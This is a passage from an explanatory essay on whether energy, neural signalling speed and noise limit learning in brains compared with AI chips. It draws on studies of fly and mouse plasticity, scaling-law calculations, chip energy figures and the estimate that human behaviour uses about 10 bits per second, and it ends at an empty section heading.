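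One proposed test is to teach flies two associations instead of one. If learning then uses twice as much energy, that energy probably goes to synapses. If it uses hardly any more, most of the energy is a fixed amount needed to form any long-term memory, and dividing it by the number of bits makes no sense.

That uncertainty matters when scaling up to people. The psychologist Thomas Landauer estimated that an adult's memory holds about 1e9 bits. At the flies' price, storing them would cost

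1e9 bits × 0.01 joules = 1e7 joules,

which a 20-watt brain uses in about six days. It is also roughly the energy in one day's food. Over a billion seconds, the learning period behind the usual estimate of lifetime learning compute, the brain uses 2e10 joules, so memory would account for 0.05% of the total.

Karbowski's figures of 0.3 to 0.8 watts for plasticity give a total of 3e8 to 8e8 joules over the same period, 30 to 80 times the fly-based estimate. His total is higher because it includes plasticity's energy use at every active synapse for every minute of its life, while the fly-based estimate counts energy only once for each bit that a person still remembers. Plasticity can therefore use a small percentage of the energy that signalling uses and still use far more than the fly-based estimate assigns to the final memories.

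The six-day figure is only an illustration. If the flies stored one bit instead of ten, it would be two months. Nobody has measured how the energy needed for learning changes between a fly and an animal with a much larger brain. Counting only what people remember at the end also leaves out what they learned and forgot, and the synaptic changes that later changes reversed. In artificial networks, these reversed changes can account for most of the energy used in learning.

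### Storing cheaply first

Li and van Rossum (2020), in *Energy efficient synaptic plasticity*, examined this waste in a perceptron, a single artificial neuron that learns to sort patterns into two classes. Whenever it puts a pattern in the wrong class, the learning rule adjusts its weights. An adjustment for one pattern often partly undoes an earlier adjustment for another, so the weights move back and forth before they reach values that classify every pattern correctly.

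Li and van Rossum assume that changing a synapse's strength, or weight, uses energy in proportion to the size of the change, whether the synapse gets stronger or weaker. The total energy is therefore proportional to the sum of all the changes. The minimum is proportional to how far each weight ends from where it started, added up over all the weights. If one weight goes up by 3, down by 2, up by 4 and down by 3, it changes by 12 units in total but ends only 2 units higher, so it uses six times the minimum energy.

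The waste gets worse as the neuron approaches its capacity. A perceptron with N synapses can learn at most about 2N random patterns. As the number of patterns, P, approaches that limit, the number of passes through the whole set grows in proportion to 1/(2 − P/N)². A perceptron with 1,000 synapses learning 1,900 patterns uses about 900 times the minimum energy. Li and van Rossum point to evidence that some real neurons also operate near their capacity. If they do, a brain that followed this rule directly would waste a great deal of energy.

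Their solution, synaptic caching, gives each weight a temporary part and a permanent part. It works as follows.

1. After each pattern, the learning rule calculates its usual adjustment and adds it to the temporary part only. Temporary changes are cheap, but they fade.
2. The neuron responds to new patterns with the sum of the two parts, so it can use what it has just learned.
3. When the temporary part of any synapse exceeds a threshold, the neuron adds all its temporary parts to the permanent ones and resets the temporary parts to zero.

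In the example above, the four changes would first partly cancel out in the temporary part, and the neuron would use the full amount of energy only for the net change of 2 units.

The energy saved depends on the threshold, and an intermediate one is best. With a low threshold, the neuron makes changes permanent before they have had time to cancel out, while with a high one it uses more energy to maintain temporary changes, some of which fade before they become permanent and have to be relearned. If temporary changes never faded and took no energy to maintain, the neuron could wait until the end of learning to make changes permanent and use only the minimum energy. Under those ideal conditions, caching saved 80% of the energy in a more realistic network of spiking neurons. It also saved energy in a multilayer network trained with the standard method.

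When temporary changes fade but take little energy to maintain, the setting that saves the most energy slows learning. That delay might be worthwhile for a brain that evolved under a tight energy budget, but not for a developer with plenty of electricity. The size of the delay in real brains depends on how much energy temporary and permanent changes use, which nobody knows.

The two forms of fly memory inspired Li and van Rossum's model, but they don't match it exactly. According to *Reinforcement learning when your life depends on it*, researchers believe that a fly forms either long-term or anaesthesia-resistant memory, not both. In the model, the memory that uses less energy is the first stage of the one that uses more. This is closer to experiments on mammals, in which strong stimulation of one synapse can also make a temporary change at a neighbouring synapse permanent.

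### Changing fewer synapses

Another way to save energy is to leave most synapses alone. In *Competitive plasticity to reduce the energetic costs of learning*, van Rossum and Pache (2024) trained networks to recognise handwritten digits with 95% accuracy, which takes at least 1e8 changes to individual synapses. If each change cost 10 mJ, learning ten digits would use as much energy as a human brain does in 14 hours. (A change at one synapse isn't the same as a bit, so the comparison is rough.)

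The standard training method changes every synapse after every example, which is especially wasteful in a large network. Van Rossum and Pache found that a network with a middle layer 100 times larger needed about a third as many examples, but the number of synapse changes rose about thirtyfold because there were so many more synapses. The total size of the changes, their other measure of energy, rose about sevenfold.

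They first tried letting only a random selection of synapses change. Choosing a new selection for every example saved no energy because it slowed learning. Keeping the same selection throughout training did save energy, but in large networks some of the changeable synapses led only to fixed ones. Choosing synapses that formed complete paths from input to output saved the most, and the energy needed for learning then no longer grew with the size of the network.

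They also proposed a rule that changes only the synapses due for the largest adjustments. They report that restricting plasticity in these ways can save a lot of energy in large networks while slowing learning only slightly. If the brain uses similar rules, its energy limit means it needs a little more time and some extra examples to learn, and a machine with energy to spare could avoid both by adjusting every connection.

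Computers might save energy the same way, by writing to memory less often, because storing two 32-bit numbers in main memory takes far more energy than multiplying them. This wouldn't necessarily reduce computation, since the computer has to calculate how large the adjustments would be before it can pick the largest.

These models count only the energy used to change synapses, not the energy used to send signals. They also assume that this energy depends on either the number of changes or their total size. If the flies' energy goes mainly to replay or another process outside the synapses, the savings in the models could be real but make little difference to the animal's total energy use.

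### Glucose use in learning mice

In a July preprint, *Learning Shapes the Energy Cost of Neural Tasks*, Xue, Rezayat and colleagues (2026) used a fluorescent protein to track glucose inside the neurons of living mice while the mice learned. Glucose drops when neurons burn it faster than they can take it in, so the researchers treated a steeper drop as a sign of higher energy use. They also tracked calcium, which indicates how active the neurons are.

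In the first task, thirsty mice ran through a maze to reach water. They learned the route within one to three attempts, and their time fell from over a minute to less than 20 seconds. Glucose in the hippocampus, a region important for learning places, dropped most steeply on the first attempt and much less on later ones. Shorter runs alone don't explain the difference, because the researchers corrected for run length. But the neurons were also less active on later runs, which could explain some of it.

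Blocking the maze's shortest route after the mice had made 15 attempts helped separate learning from activity. The mice again needed more than a minute, and their glucose use rose, but the overall activity of the neurons didn't change significantly. Glucose use was minimal while a mouse ran down a familiar corridor towards the new obstacle, and higher when it came back along the same corridor looking for another route.

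Learning a movement gave a similar result over a longer period. Mice practised reaching for a pellet in seven sessions over four days, and their success rate rose from 20% to 50%. The motor cortex, which controls movement, used less glucose per successful reach as training went on, again without a significant change in overall activity. Glucose use in the hippocampus stayed the same during this task.

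Xue and colleagues then used drugs to interfere with learning. One drug, which blocks a receptor needed for synaptic plasticity, prevented the mice from improving and removed the high glucose use of the first session. Another, which stops protein production, delayed learning when the researchers gave it after each of the first three sessions, and glucose use stayed high. The researchers propose that plasticity causes the high initial glucose use and that new proteins then help rebuild the circuit so that it can do the task with less glucose. They suggest that learning may generally reduce the energy a task requires.

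If so, the energy a brain saves each time the animal uses the skill offsets some of the energy it used to learn it. The experiment can't show how quickly these savings add up, because it measured relative changes in fluorescence, not joules. It also measured large groups of neurons together, so it can't separate the energy used to change synapses from the energy used by signals that shift from one neuron to another while overall activity stays the same.

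The results don't contradict the fly experiments either, because the measurements cover different periods. Xue and colleagues recorded glucose while the mice were running or reaching. The flies use the extra energy for consolidation, much of which happens after training. To find out whether consolidation takes similar energy in mammals, researchers would have to keep measuring in the hours after the animal stops the task.

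## What would a brain learn with more than 20 watts?

Changing synapses seems to use only a small share of the brain's energy, so a larger supply probably wouldn't help learning much by allowing more of those changes. It might help by powering more signals. The brain could then keep more neurons active at once, make its signals more precise, or support more neurons. A machine's owner can already do something similar by buying more chips and electricity.

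### How many neurons can fire at once

The cortex, the folded outer layer of the brain, has too little energy to keep many of its neurons active at once. Lennie (2003) estimated in *The Cost of Cortical Computation* that one spike from a human cortical neuron uses about 2.4 billion molecules of ATP. About half of this goes to the currents that the spike sets off in other neurons, and a third to sending the spike along the neuron's own fibre.

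The cortex makes about 3.4e21 ATP molecules a minute, but housekeeping and resting voltages use most of them. That leaves 3.9e20 for pumping back the ions that spikes let through, which takes 2.2e9 molecules per spike. The cortex has 1.9e10 neurons, so their average firing rate can be no higher than

3.9e20 ÷ 60 ÷ 2.2e9 ÷ 1.9e10 ≈ 0.16 spikes per second,

or one spike every six seconds.

A neuron working on a task can fire 50 times a second or more for a short time. If all the others stayed silent, the cortex could support 50 spikes per second in 1 neuron out of 312. When Lennie used a set of assumptions that all lower the energy needed per spike, the average rate rose to 0.94 spikes per second, which would allow 1 neuron in 53 to fire that fast. A busy region can exceed the average by taking more glucose, but only if other regions stay quiet.

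Spikes use only a small part of the total, though. By Lennie's figures, they use 13% of the cortex's energy, and the cortex uses 44% of the brain's, so cortical spikes take about 1.1 of the brain's 20 watts. If the blood could deliver another 10 watts and all of it went to these spikes, cortical neurons could fire nearly ten times as often.

That wouldn't let the cortex represent ten times as much. Suppose each neuron is either active or silent, and a fraction p of them are active at any moment. According to information theory, each neuron can then convey at most

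−p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂ (1 − p) bits.

| Share of neurons active | Bits per neuron | Bits per active neuron |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 312 | 0.031 | 9.7 |
| 1 in 31 | 0.20 | 6.4 |
| 1 in 2 | 1 | 2 |

Ten times as many active neurons can represent six to seven times as much information. Sparse activity gets the most information from each spike, which suits a brain with little energy. Lennie cites models in which it is most energy-efficient for 1% to 4% of neurons to be active. With more energy, a brain could represent more by using more neurons at once, but this calculation does not show that it would learn faster.

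### The price of sending signals

Most of the energy the cortex uses to handle information goes to moving it. In *Communication consumes 35 times more energy than computation in the human cortex*, Levy and Calvert (2021) treat combining incoming signals as computation and sending spikes to other neurons as communication. An earlier version of their paper, *Cerebral cortical communication overshadows computational energy-use*, puts cortical computation at 0.1 watts and long-distance communication at 3.5 watts.

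The ratio depends heavily on how one divides the energy budget. In Lennie's breakdown, the currents in receiving neurons use 52% of a spike's energy. If all of that counted as computation, the two uses of energy would be roughly equal.

Chips have the same problem. According to *Dendritic nonlinearities mitigate communication costs*, adding two 32-bit numbers can take about 20 femtojoules, while fetching them from memory can take 1.3 nanojoules, roughly 64,000 times as much. A synapse stores its strength where it uses it, so it doesn't need to fetch it. Chips reduce the energy spent on fetching by loading a parameter once and applying it to many inputs.

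Developers also limit communication by design, even though they have far more than 20 watts. In a mixture-of-experts model, each token passes through only some of the network's parameters. *Beyond scaling* compares this to how primate brains keep a smaller share of long-range connections as they grow. Sparse activity is useful even without a tight energy budget, because it also saves computation.

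A brain with more energy could maintain more long-distance connections, and there is some evidence that these help. Scientific American's *The Physical Limits to Genius* describes a 2009 study of 29 people by Edward Bullmore and his collaborators. The people with the fastest and most direct communication between brain areas had the best working memory, the ability to hold a small amount of information in mind. A 2014 study by Emiliano Santarnecchi found a similar link with IQ. Both results are correlations. Energy also isn't the only limit on adding connections, because extra fibres take up space and push apart the regions they connect.

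### Mice on short rations

In *Neocortex saves energy by reducing coding precision during food scarcity*, Padamsey, Katsanevaki and colleagues (2022) studied how a smaller energy supply affects signals in the mouse brain. They restricted the food of male mice for two to three weeks until the mice were 15% lighter. They let the mice eat their fill before each recording to separate the effects of a long shortage from those of hunger.

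In the visual cortex, the excitatory currents flowing into neurons fell by 29%, and so did the ATP needed to reverse them. The neurons fired as often as before. Their resting voltage had moved closer to the threshold for a spike, and a given current changed their voltage more. These changes also made random fluctuations more likely to set off a spike. Each neuron normally responds to lines at a particular angle, and the range of angles that triggered a response became 32% wider.

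The loss affected only fine distinctions. A computer program using the neurons' activity could tell outdoor scenes from home-cage scenes equally well in both groups of mice, but it did worse with the underfed mice when the scenes were similar.

Padamsey and colleagues then taught mice to swim towards one of two striped patterns to escape a water maze. The underfed mice learned this easy task as quickly as the others. When the researchers made the patterns harder to tell apart, the underfed mice did worse when the stripes differed by 7.5 degrees in angle, but not when they differed by 10. Having less energy had made their vision less precise. A learner with less precise signals might need more examples to learn a fine distinction, but the experiment didn't test this.

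The mice seem to have saved energy in response to a signal about their reserves. Fat releases the hormone leptin, and the underfed mice had little of it. Ten days of extra leptin restored the precision of their visual neurons while their food was still restricted. Their brains could therefore have maintained normal precision on that diet, at least for a while.

Female mice responded differently in a follow-up study, *Sex-specific resilience of neocortex to food restriction* (Padamsey, Katsanevaki and colleagues, 2024). The researchers had to cut females' food more than males' to produce the same weight loss, yet the females' leptin, cortical energy use and neuronal selectivity didn't fall significantly. The researchers couldn't rule out a smaller effect.

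A mild shortage may even be useful. Padamsey and colleagues mention an experiment in which the visual cortex was more plastic in rats on a diet that slowed their growth without making them lose weight. None of these experiments gave an animal more energy than a normal diet supplies, so they can't show whether extra energy would help a well-fed brain learn better.

### Larger brains

Extra energy could support more neurons instead of making each one more active. A brain's energy use rises in proportion to its number of neurons, according to *Information Thermodynamics*, so 40 watts could support about twice as many neurons as 20 watts.

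Food probably limited the size of our ancestors' brains. According to Scientific American, the neuroscientist Suzana Herculano-Houzel thinks that great apes had to divide their calories between a large body and a large brain. Their brains have 20 to 40 billion neurons and use about 9% of their calories, and the apes have to spend up to eight hours a day looking for food. Humans have 86 billion neurons. She thinks our ancestors could feed such a brain only because they learned to cook, which let them get more calories from the same food.

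Brain size alone doesn't make an animal clever, however. A cow's brain is more than 100 times as large as a mouse's, but the cow isn't any smarter. In most mammals, neurons get bigger and further apart as the brain grows, and wiring takes up more of the space. Primate neurons mostly stay small, so a larger primate brain has many more of them. A rodent with 86 billion neurons would need a brain weighing 45 kilograms.

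People with larger brains tend to score slightly higher on IQ tests. In 2015, Jakob Pietschnig and colleagues combined 88 studies, covering more than 8,000 people in total, and found a correlation of 0.24 between brain volume and IQ. Differences in volume account for about 6% of the variation in scores. If adult brains typically differ from the average volume by about 10%, a brain 10% larger than average goes with about 3.6 extra IQ points.

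If this trend held, doubling brain size would give about 26 points, close to the 30 points Forethought allows for doubling the computation in human lifetime learning. But nobody has a brain twice the average size, and part of the correlation may come from things that affect both brain size and scores, such as childhood nutrition.

### How much data a larger network saves

Artificial networks allow a cleaner test, because researchers can change their size without changing the learning method. The Chinchilla law predicts a network's error as E + A/N^α + B/D^β, where N is the network's size, D is the amount of training data, and the other terms are constants. An infinitely large network has no error from limited size (A/N^α), so it can match a smaller network's total error with more error from limited data (B/D^β), and therefore with less data.

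One example is a network the size of DeepMind's Chinchilla, with 70 billion parameters trained on 1.4 trillion tokens. DeepMind's 2022 fit gave A = 406.4, B = 410.7, α = 0.34 and β = 0.28. In 2024 Tamay Besiroglu and colleagues found problems with this fit and published corrected values of A = 482, B = 2,085, α = 0.348 and β = 0.366.

| Step | 2022 constants | 2024 refit |
|---|---|---|
| Error from limited size | 0.083 | 0.081 |
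| Error from limited data | 0.163 | 0.075 |
| Both together | 0.247 | 0.157 |
| How much the data error can grow | 1.51 times | 2.08 times |
| Data saved (growth to the power 1/β) | 4.4 times | 7.4 times |

In the refit, less of the error comes from limited data, so removing the error from limited network size makes more difference. But even an infinitely large network would need between a seventh and a quarter as much data.

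Forethought's estimate that about 10 times less data would be needed, which the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel also gives in *The data black hole at the center of AI* (2026), is for a network that makes the best use of a fixed amount of computation. In such a network, the error from limited size is β/α times the error from limited data. An unlimited network could therefore reach the same total error with (1 + β/α)^(1/β) times less data, however much computation the original network used. This factor is 8.5 with the 2022 constants and 7.1 with the refit. The 2022 constants give a smaller factor for Chinchilla, 4.4, because they imply that it was too large for its data and had less to gain from growing.

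Patel uses the calculation to argue against the common hope that AI models will learn from as little data as people do once they are as large as the brain. He puts the largest models at roughly 5 trillion parameters and the brain at 100 trillion synapses, about 20 times more. By this law, increasing model size can close less than one of the 5 to 6 orders of magnitude in the data gap, so Patel concludes that people are on a different scaling curve.

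Most of the saving in data also comes from the first increases in network size, and it requires more computation. A network ten times larger reduces total computation only if it needs less than a tenth of the data. Under the scaling law, that never happens when the original network is Chinchilla's size.

| Size compared with Chinchilla | Data saved, 2022 constants | Data saved, 2024 refit | Extra computation, 2024 refit |
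|---|---|---|---|
| 10 times | 2.4 times | 3.6 times | 2.8 times |
| 100 times | 3.4 times | 5.5 times | 18 times |
| 1,000 times | 3.9 times | 6.5 times | 150 times |
| Unlimited | 4.4 times | 7.4 times | Unlimited |

A network with as many parameters as the brain has synapses would be about 1,400 times as large as Chinchilla, near the end of the curve. Extra size therefore helps when data is scarce and energy is plentiful, but it makes a learner use compute less efficiently.

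Size matters much more when a network is too small. According to the refit, a network with fewer than about 11 billion parameters could never match Chinchilla's error, even with unlimited data. Self-driving cars may have a similar problem, because the network that steers has to fit in the car's computer. Comparing how much driving data such a network needs with how much a teenager needs could therefore make its learning method look worse than it is.

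The law also comes from networks that saw most of their data only once. A brain-sized network with only a lifetime's worth of data would be far outside that range and might memorise its examples. Kim and colleagues studied this problem in *Pre-training under infinite compute* (2025) by testing how low the error could go with unlimited computation. They trained language models on 200 million tokens, which is also Patel's estimate of the language a person hears and reads by adulthood.

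Repeating the data and enlarging the network helped at first, but then the models began to overfit, learning their examples too closely and doing worse on new text. Kim and colleagues prevented this with much stronger weight decay, which keeps parameters small. Training many separate networks and averaging their predictions improved the results further. They estimated by extrapolation that, with unlimited computation, the combination would need about a fifth as much data as their baseline.

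This is close to the saving from the scaling law, though the two measure different things. Kim and colleagues also changed the training method, so not all of their gain came from extra computation. Even a factor of 5 leaves most of the gap between models and people unexplained.

### Energy per operation in brains and chips

If more energy mainly lets a learner perform more operations, the value of that energy depends on how many operations each joule supports. The brain's lifetime learning compute of 1e24 FLOP uses 2e10 joules, which is 5e13 FLOP per joule.

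If chips performed 1e13 FLOP per joule, a convenient round figure, the same computation would take 1e11 joules, five times as much as the brain uses. This figure is optimistic for training. Nvidia's B200, a chip widely used for AI, draws up to 1,000 watts and can perform about 2.25e15 16-bit operations per second, or 2.3e12 per joule. It approaches 1e13 only with 4-bit numbers, which are less precise. Training also rarely keeps a chip fully busy. The table assumes that electricity costs 10 cents per kilowatt-hour and that a chip running at 40% of its peak speed still draws full power.

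| Learner | FLOP per joule | Energy for 1e24 FLOP | Cost of electricity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brain | 5e13 | 2e10 joules | $560 |
| Chip, round figure | 1e13 | 1e11 joules | $2,800 |
| B200, 16-bit, peak speed | 2.3e12 | 4.4e11 joules | $12,000 |
| B200, 16-bit, 40% of peak | 9e11 | 1.1e12 joules | $31,000 |

On these figures, the brain is between 5 and 55 times more energy-efficient than the chip. But Carlsmith's main range for the brain's rate is much wider, from 1e13 to 1e17 FLOP per second. The B200 at peak speed is more efficient than the brain at the bottom of that range, while at the top the brain is more than 2,000 times as efficient as the B200. *Physical principles for scalable neural recording* cites an estimate near the top, at least 1e17 operations per second on 15 watts, but warns against taking the analogy with computers literally.

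Some comparisons make the brain's lead in energy efficiency look far larger. Chiel, Coggan and colleagues (2026) point out in *Brain-inspired energy efficient technologies for next-generation artificial intelligence* that the brain uses over a million times less power than the largest supercomputer. But a supercomputer also does much more arithmetic. Japan's Fugaku draws about 30 megawatts, 1.5 million times as much as a brain, and performs 4.5e17 FLOP per second, 450 times the central estimate for a brain. By that estimate, it uses about 3,000 times as much energy per operation. AI chips narrow the gap further because they use less precise numbers than scientific supercomputers do.

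### Is the brain close to the physical limit?

Jacob Cannell, who doubts that AI could become vastly more intelligent within days, argues that the brain is near the practical limits of energy efficiency. If he is right, chips that matched the brain's efficiency would have little room to improve. If the brain were a million times less efficient than the limit allows, chips could keep improving by that factor after matching the brain.

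At first sight, there seems to be even more room than that. Landauer's limit, the minimum energy needed to erase one bit of information, is about 3e-21 joules at body temperature. A brain that performs 1e15 operations per second on 20 watts uses 2e-14 joules per operation, about 7 million times that limit. Levy and Calvert find that a neuron uses about 100 million times the theoretical minimum energy for computation.

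Cannell thinks no practical computer could come close to this minimum. A synapse works with graded strengths, so each of its operations is worth more than one bit. A reliable bit also takes more energy than Landauer's limit. Most importantly, computers have to move bits, and Cannell calculates that sending one down a wire takes energy in proportion to the distance. Since the brain already keeps memory and computation together in its synapses, he thinks there is little energy left to save.

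One objection critics raise to Cannell's physics is that he treats the energy lost in wires as a basic limit, when it depends on how engineers build them. For example, an ordinary copper network cable can carry 10 billion bits per second in each direction over 100 metres, using 2 to 5 watts at each end. That is 2 to 5 picojoules per bit per metre, far less than Cannell's formula gives at the cable's voltage. Superconducting or optical connections might use even less.

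Critics also doubt Cannell's claim that heat limits how small a brain-like computer could be. His calculation assumed that the computer loses heat by radiation, but brains and chips lose it mostly to blood, air or a cooling liquid. An engineer could use a colder liquid, which would also lower Landauer's limit. Cannell replied that the brain already has liquid cooling, and that shrinking a computer reduces the heat it produces by less than it reduces the surface through which that heat escapes.

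The most basic objection is that Landauer's limit applies to erasing information, and a reversible computer, which could run its steps backwards, would avoid most erasure. Cannell accepts that such machines might eventually be far more efficient than a brain, but his claim is about conventional computers, and he doesn't expect reversible ones to matter soon. This restriction makes his claim compatible with Levy and Calvert's factor of 1e8, which measures the distance to an ideal that nobody knows how to build, but also much weaker as a claim about what machines could ever do.

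The dispute matters less for learning, because a brain could get as many operations out of each joule as physics allows and still waste most of them on a poor learning method. Cannell thinks the brain's methods are efficient too, partly because evolution produced them along with the brain's hardware, but he calls this argument softer and less quantitative. Critics reply that people differ greatly in ability although their brains use about the same energy, so most brains can't be getting the most out of it. Cannell attributes these differences to small variations in the brain that compound with different experiences.

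### Buying more power

AI developers may not need to match the brain's efficiency, because they can buy more energy. A computer that needed 1,000 times as much power as a brain would draw 20 kilowatts, and the electricity would cost about $2 an hour. People similarly accept that an airliner uses far more energy than a bird, because the airliner is faster and carries more.

Cannell argues that more power isn't enough without more memory. By his estimate, a modern AI chip performs about as many operations as a brain but has roughly 1,000 times less memory, so a brain-sized network would have to be spread over about 1,000 chips. Those chips could run about 1,000 copies of the network at the speed of a brain, but they couldn't run one copy 1,000 times faster. Each copy would use about a kilowatt, 50 times as much as a brain, but the electricity would cost only about 10 cents an hour. By his figures,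 electricity would be a minor expense for a machine that learns as well as a person.

Energy becomes a serious limit when the learner needs far more computation than a person does. Forethought assumes that training an AI researcher would take 1e28 FLOP. On B200 chips running at 40% of their peak, that would use about 1.1e16 joules and cost around $310 million in electricity. Finishing in 100 days would require 1.3 gigawatts, roughly the output of a large nuclear reactor. A learning method that needed a tenth of the computation would cut the electricity bill to about $31 million.

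## Do slow and noisy signals hold back learning?

Extra power also lets a machine learn sooner, because its owner can run more chips at once and each chip works far faster than a neuron. A brain can't speed itself up this way. Its signals are slow, and many fail at the synapse. The main effect of slow signals is that learning takes longer. And because many signals fail, a brain could need more examples to tell a real pattern from a coincidence.

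### How fast signals travel

The table compares round textbook figures for brains and AI chips.

| | Brain | AI chips |
|---|---|---|
| How often one unit acts | A busy neuron fires about 50 times a second | A clock ticks 1 to 2 billion times a second |
| Speed along a connection | 1 to 100 metres per second | 200 million metres per second in optical fibre |
| Delay in passing a signal on | About a millisecond at a synapse | About a microsecond between nearby chips |

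A signal travelling at 10 metres per second takes 15 milliseconds to cross a brain 15 centimetres long. Light in a fibre crosses a 200-metre data centre in one microsecond.

Thicker fibres would speed up the brain's signals, but they would use much more energy and space. According to Scientific American, doubling the width of an axon, the fibre that carries a neuron's spikes, doubles its energy use and makes the spikes only about 40% faster. If that trend held, signals ten times as fast would need axons about 100 times as wide, which would use 100 times the energy and fill 10,000 times the space.

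A faster brain might not have helped our ancestors much. *More Electrodes, Faster Minds?* (Jiang, 2026) describes the neuroscientist György Buzsáki's suggestion that muscles help set the brain's timing. As mammals evolved, their brains grew several thousandfold in volume, but brain rhythms stayed at similar frequencies, and the proteins that make muscles contract also stayed much the same. A command that arrived before the muscles could respond would have been wasted. If Buzsáki is right, slow signals are an example of Bostrom and Sandberg's changed tradeoffs, because a machine without muscles doesn't need to keep the brain's timing.

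### How many steps fit into a thought

Slow signals limit how many steps the brain can take in sequence. Suppose a neuron needs 10 milliseconds to collect its inputs, fire and affect the next neuron. *There Are Conscious and Unconscious Agendas in the Brain* puts an adult's reaction time to something seen at about a fifth of a second, which leaves room for about 20 steps in a row, including those that move the hand. *Artificial Stupidity* gives a time of up to 100 milliseconds for the brain to process a complex image, or up to 10 steps. ResNet-152, the image-recognition network whose training Carlsmith used as an example, passes each picture through 152 layers in sequence. The brain makes up for having so few steps in a row by using huge numbers of neurons at each one.

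At 10 milliseconds per step, a calculation with 1,000 dependent steps would take a brain ten seconds, no matter how many neurons it used. People can think for much longer than that, but the delay matters when they must respond sooner or when a learning method needs more sequential steps than fit in a lifetime. A billion seconds has room for 1e11 of these steps. A machine that took one step every microsecond would finish them in 28 hours.

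Slow signals could therefore waste computation indirectly, by ruling out methods that take less total work but need many steps in sequence. Forethought counts slow signals as a constraint for this kind of reason.

### Ten bits per second

Human behaviour is slower than the speed of neurons would suggest. In *The Unbearable Slowness of Being*, Zheng and Meister (2024) estimate that people act on only about 10 bits of information per second. One bit is the answer to a yes-or-no question when both answers are equally likely, so ten bits pick out one possibility from about a thousand. Meister told The Transmitter that a typist could produce any one of roughly 1,000 different strings of letters in the next second.

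Zheng and Meister get the figure by choosing a task, counting only the actions that change its outcome, and calculating how much uncertainty each action removes. For example, an expert typist produces 120 words a minute, or about 10 characters a second. English is so predictable that each character carries only about 1 bit, so the typist produces about 10 bits per second. How hard the typist strikes a key doesn't count, because it doesn't change the text. Most people are slower. The 168,000 volunteers in a Finnish analysis, described in the Hawaii Tribune-Herald's *The speed of human thought lags far behind your internet connection*, typed 51 words a minute on average, or about 4 bits per second.

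Finger speed doesn't seem to be what limits people. In blindfolded speedcubing, a player studies a scrambled Rubik's cube, puts on a blindfold and solves it. The cube has 4.3e19 arrangements, about 2 to the power of 65, so studying it means taking in about 65 bits. Tommy Cherry studied the cube in 5.5 seconds, a rate of 11.8 bits per second, with little need for fast movement. Zheng and Meister collected similar figures for other tasks.

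| Task | Bits per second |
|---|---|
| Memorising binary digits for five minutes | 4.9 |
| Responding to one of several lamps | about 5 |
| Playing Tetris at the highest level | about 7 |
| Typing English at expert speed | 10 |
| Inspecting a Rubik's cube | 11.8 |
| Memorising a deck of cards | 17.7 |
| Reading English | 28 to 45 |
| Speaking, in 17 languages | 39 |
| Recognising objects | 30 to 50 |

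"About 10" bits per second is a rough average of estimates that differ by a factor of ten. Some of the spread comes from differences in what is counted. For speech, *What Needs to be Known in Order to Perform a Meaningful Scientific Comparison* (2025) cites estimates of about 39 bits per second for the sounds and about 13 for the words. People pointing with a computer mouse reached 4.8 to 6.4 bits per second in *Comparison of Point-and-Click Performance Between the Brainfingers BCI and the Mouse*.

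The senses take in far more than this. A cone cell in the eye can transmit about 270 bits per second, so 6 million cones can transmit about 1.6 billion. Zheng and Meister round this down to a billion and conclude that the senses take in 100 million times as much information as behaviour uses. They call this ratio perhaps the largest unexplained number in brain science.

A shortage of neurons can't explain why a whole person transmits only about 10 bits per second. Zheng and Meister calculate that a single cortical neuron transmits that much if it fires a few times a second and each spike carries about 2 bits. At Lennie's much lower average of 0.16 spikes per second, one neuron would transmit only 0.3 bits per second, but about 30 neurons could still match the whole person. Spikes may also carry more than 2 bits. *Information processing in living systems* (2014) puts the theoretical maximum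 at up to ten bits per spike for neurons that fire a few times a second and time their spikes to within a few milliseconds.

Zheng and Meister think much of the gap arises because people do one thing at a time. Even chess grandmasters consider moves one after another, though a player who could examine them all at once would have a great advantage. Zheng and Meister can't say why the brain works this way. Lack of space doesn't seem to be the reason, since a realistic model of a decision-making circuit needs just 2,000 neurons and hundreds of such circuits would fit in a square millimetre of cortex. One explanation they discuss is that the first nervous systems steered animals towards food, and an animal can move in only one direction at a time. The neuroscientist Anthony Zador told Scientific American that conscious thought seems to have a built-in speed limit, but that nobody really knows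 why.

### What the estimate leaves out

Neuroscientist Britton Sauerbrei accepts the estimate for conscious tasks but thinks that counting unconscious ones, such as walking, could give much higher rates, according to Case Western Reserve University's *Med's Britton Sauerbrei examines a new study estimating the human brain's information* (2025). Paradromics, which makes brain implants and so has an interest in a high figure, calculated a rate of about 465 bits per second for posture, assuming 14 groups of joints, each with 10 possible positions, sampled 10 times a second.

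That figure is too high because it treats every position of every joint as equally likely, just as counting the keys on a keyboard treats every key as equally likely. Where a walker's knee will be in a tenth of a second is easy to predict. Jiang adds that the spinal cord, the muscles and feedback from the senses handle most of the detail of a movement, so the brain's higher levels may only have to choose the goal. He also points out that all the measurements come from behaviour, so they can't rule out a faster stream of plans that people never express.

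For learning, it matters more whether people absorb information that they never act on. Zheng and Meister conclude that unconscious visual learning takes in very little, based on experiments with kittens. Researchers raised the kittens among vertical stripes, so the orientations of the edges they saw spanned only about 40 of a possible 180 degrees, and the wiring of their visual cortex changed. Describing this restriction takes only log₂(180/40), or about 2 bits. But that figure covers only the property that the researchers manipulated. An animal that has learned to recognise hundreds of things by sight must have stored more than a few bits about them.

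If 10 bits per second did limit what people learn, an adult would have taken in at most 1e10 bits in a billion seconds, or a little over a gigabyte. DeepMind's Chinchilla was trained on 1.4 trillion tokens of text, which contain 5.6e12 bits at four characters per token and 1 bit per character. A person would need almost 18,000 years to take in that much at 10 bits per second.

A slow learner can't learn the way language models do, because it would die long before it had seen enough data. Slowness reduces the supply of data rather than wasting it, and that may be one reason why evolution produced a learner that needs so little.

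### Thirty years in three days

Machines don't have to wait so long. Ten thousand chips that each sustain 4e14 FLOP per second perform 4e18 together, so the computation in a human's lifetime learning would take them

1e24 FLOP ÷ 4e18 FLOP per second = 250,000 seconds,

or about three days instead of 30 years. The machine works 4,000 times as fast as the brain, but it performs the same amount of computation and needs the same data. It saves only time.

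The calculation assumes that the chips can share the work, which they largely can when the machine learns from recorded experience. Each chip processes different examples, and the machine combines the resulting adjustments. But after a certain point, using more examples in each round produces nearly the same adjustment. Adding chips then still saves a little time, but it wastes data and computation.

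Dividing the learning among copies of a network may work for reading an encyclopedia, but it suits subjects like mathematics less well, because students need the early lessons to understand the later ones. A single network could take the lessons in order, but to run 4,000 times as fast as a brain, it would have to finish in 2.5 microseconds a step that takes a neuron 10 milliseconds. That is only a little longer than a message takes to get from one chip to another. If Cannell is right that chips have too little memory to run a single brain-sized network this fast, the machine would have to consist of 4,000 copies that each had three days of experience and pooled what they learned.

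### When the world sets the pace

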